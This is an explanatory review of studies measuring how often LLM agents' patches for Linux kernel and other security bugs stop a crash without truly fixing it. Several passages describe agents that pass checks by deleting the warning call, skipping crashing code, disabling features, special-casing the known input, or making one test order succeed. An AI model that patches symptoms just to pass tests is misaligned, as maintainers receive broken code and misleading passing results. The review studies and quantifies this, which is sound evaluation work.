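*Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (Shehada, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents RGym, a test system built around 143 memory errors that the fuzzer Syzkaller had found in the Linux kernel. Each error came with a reproducer, a short program that triggers the crash. RGym compiles the patched kernel and runs the reproducer in a loop for ten minutes on 26 virtual machines. About a third of the reproducers don't trigger the bug every time, so a useless patch could pass by luck with fewer runs.

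The researchers' repair tool, using GPT-4o and up to three attempts, stopped the crash for 37.8 per cent of the bugs. They then took 31 random GPT-4o patches that had stopped the crash and compared them with the developers' fixes. Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *kAgent*, had already made a similar comparison of patches for 79 bugs. Those patches came from CrashFixer (since renamed kAgent), a more expensive system that forms hypotheses about the cause of a crash and tests them in turn.

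| Verdict | Definition for RGym | RGym | Definition for CrashFixer | CrashFixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibly correct | Does the same as the developers' fix | 10 (32%) | Does the same as the developers' fix | 26 (33%) |
| Helpful | Changes the right functions but does not properly address the root cause | 7 (23%) | Targets the root cause but is not fully equivalent | 12 (15%) |
| Wrong | Stops the crash but has little or no similarity to the developers' fix | 14 (45%) | Stops the crash by altering or removing functionality | 41 (52%) |

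(The CrashFixer researchers call the first group "plausible", which is not the word's usual sense.)

Shehada and colleagues take the similar shares as a sign that their simpler tool does about as well as CrashFixer. The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because RGym's sample has only 31 patches, so its true share of wrong ones could be anywhere from about 29 to 62 per cent. The two groups also define "helpful" differently. RGym's helpful patches leave the root cause in place, so they are wrong by the usual definition, and counting them as wrong raises the total to 21 of 31 (68 per cent). Some of CrashFixer's helpful patches may be acceptable, so its share lies between 52 and 67 per cent. RGym's reviewers also judged patches partly by their similarity to the developers' fix, so they may have rejected a good repair of a different kind.

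Some of the patches are clearly wrong. In one CrashFixer case, the "crash" was a warning that the kernel had reached an unexpected situation. The developers added code to handle that situation, while CrashFixer deleted the call that issued the warning.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on a larger set of 534 kernel bugs. Their best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped 74 per cent of the crashes, but only about 20 per cent of its patches both stopped the crash and matched the developers' fix. A language model judged the match by voting nine times on each patch. It accepted only patches with the same structure and logic as the developers' fix, though details such as variable names could differ. On the 79 CrashFixer patches, its verdicts matched the human ones about 90 per cent of the time.

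The researchers treat the two figures as bounds on the share of valid patches. At most 74 per cent can be valid, because a valid patch must stop the crash. At least 20 per cent should be valid, because their logic is identical to that of the developers' patches, though this bound is approximate since the judge makes mistakes. So between 0 and 73 per cent of the patches that stopped a crash could be wrong, a range too wide to confirm or contradict the manual checks.

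### Running the developers' tests on vulnerability patches

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, October 2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for evaluating vulnerability patches. Three of them (SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix) accept a patch if one known input no longer sets off a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it detects an error such as misuse of memory.

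To measure what a crash test misses, the researchers assembled their own set of 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C or C++, Go and Rust. They checked each patch in four steps:

1. They built the patched program.
2. They ran the crashing input ten times.
3. They ran the project's existing tests.
4. They added the tests that the developers had written for their own fix, and ran the suite again.

The tests added in the last step are much like SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests, so the experiment shows how many of the patches that pass a crash test would fail a SWE-bench-style check.

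| Model | Crashes stopped, of 112 | Also pass the developers' new tests | Fail those tests | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 49 | 38 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 54 | 41 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 68 | 33 | 33% |

The existing tests would have caught few of these failures, since about 95 per cent or more of each model's patches passed them.

Le, Shi and Xing describe patches that skip the crashing code, disable a feature or make an exception for the one known input, but they don't break the failures down by cause. They also work through a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated the empty array as a string. One possible patch raises an error whenever either endpoint reaching that code is not a string. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests,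 but it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. The developers' new test includes that call.

The failure rates only approximate the share of wrong patches, because developers' tests can reject correct patches and accept wrong ones, as they do on SWE-bench. The researchers removed one source of false rejections. Agents often edit the same test files as the developers, which can prevent the new tests from being added, so the researchers restored those files before adding the tests. Before that change, these conflicts affected up to about a third of the bugs in a run.

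*PatchBench* gives similar rates for newer agents by another method. Shen and colleagues fuzzed each vulnerable program to find related crashing inputs and harmless ones. On the harmless inputs, the agent's version had to give the same output as a version fixed with a reference patch, from which they had removed unrelated changes. They also ran the project's unit tests. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 207 of 213 tasks. In 33 of those, a related input still set off a sanitizer. In another 48, the patch stopped all the known crashes but failed a check of normal behaviour. That left 126 tasks solved, so 39 per cent of the patches that stopped the original crash failed a further check. However, the researchers had chosen bugs whose fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, where a patch is most likely to treat only the symptom.

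### Bugs at Google

Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, tried an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs from Google's internal issue tracker. People had reported 78 of them, sanitizers had reported 50, and the other 50 came from a tool that finds tests whose results depend on the order they run in. For instance, a test may pass only if another test has already set up data that both use.

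Passerine, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, made 20 separate attempts at each bug. The researchers counted a bug as having a plausible patch if any attempt passed the tests that reproduced it. They then judged by hand whether any plausible patch had the same effect as the developers' fix, ignoring tests the developers had added. One of three researchers examined each patch and consulted the other two on complex cases.

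| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | With a plausible patch | With an equivalent patch | Plausible patches but none equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Automatic tools | 100 | 73 (73%) | 43 (43%) | 30 of 73 (41%) |
| – sanitizers | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) | 8 of 39 (21%) |
| – test-order tool | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) | 22 of 34 (65%) |

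The gap between the plausible and equivalent rates is under 8 percentage points for bugs reported by people and 30 points for those reported by tools. Rondon and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests. For a bug reported by a person, the test came from the developers' fix and Passerine never saw it, so a patch had to produce the behaviour the developers wanted. For a test-order bug, the check ran the tests in one particular order that had made a test fail, so a patch could pass by making that order work while leaving the tests dependent on one another. The researchers suggest trying more orders, which would catch some of these patches.

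Part of the difference in percentage points arises because Passerine found far fewer plausible patches for the bugs that people reported. Among bugs with a plausible patch, 30 per cent of those reported by people and 21 per cent of those reported by sanitizers had no equivalent patch, a difference that could easily be chance with so few bugs. The test-order bugs account for most of the contrast between human and machine reports.

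The developers' tests were probably fairer here than in SWE-bench, because the researchers had excluded bugs whose tests required a name or text that nobody could infer from the report or the code, like `get_annotation` in the type-hints task. But only one person judged most of the patches, and the judges had built the agent, so the verdicts have the same weaknesses as those for the early Java repair tools.

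The table counts a bug as repaired if at least one of 20 attempts produced an equivalent patch, even if other attempts produced wrong patches that also passed. The 21 per cent for sanitizer bugs is therefore not comparable with the 45 to 52 per cent of individual kernel patches that reviewers called wrong. A randomly chosen passing patch from Passerine could be more likely to be wrong than the table suggests.

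### What raises or lowers the share of wrong patches

These studies used different models, programs and judges, so comparisons between them are weak evidence. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

Letting an agent see or repeat the crash test seems to produce more patches that pass it without producing many more good ones. When Le, Shi and Xing gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the programs that triggered 62 Go bugs, the number of crashes it stopped rose from 43 to 59, but the number of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The share failing those tests therefore grew from 40 to 49 per cent. The contrast was sharper when Huang and colleagues let an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro test its kernel patches before submitting them. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 58 to 75 per cent, while the share of bugs with an equivalent patch stayed at about 15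 per cent. Some of the additional patches may be correct in ways the strict judge did not recognise. Even so, the pattern resembles the refinement experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, where most of the patches gained by revising against a test were wrong.

When the same kernel agent was told which files the developers had changed, it stopped fewer crashes (69 per cent) but matched the developers' fix slightly more often (17 per cent). Without this information, an agent tends to edit the code where the program crashed. Shen and colleagues looked at 92 SEC-bench bugs that the developers had fixed outside the functions named in the crash report. For these bugs, 64 per cent of Codex's patches changed a function named in the report.

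In the study by Le, Shi and Xing, the share of crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests also varied by language. With Claude Sonnet 4.0, 14 of 23 such patches failed for C and C++, 17 of 43 for Go and 7 of 21 for Rust. The numbers are small and the bugs differ in kind, so the language itself may not be the cause.

Broader checks before submission probably help. *SoK* (2026), a review of an automated security contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, reports manual checks of patches that had passed every automatic check. Reviewers found 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38 per cent) wrong, compared with 16 to 21 per cent of those from the more accurate contest systems. Those systems all tested patches against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model review the result. They also differed from Claude Code in other ways, so the comparison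 can't show how much of the difference in accuracy came from the extra checks.
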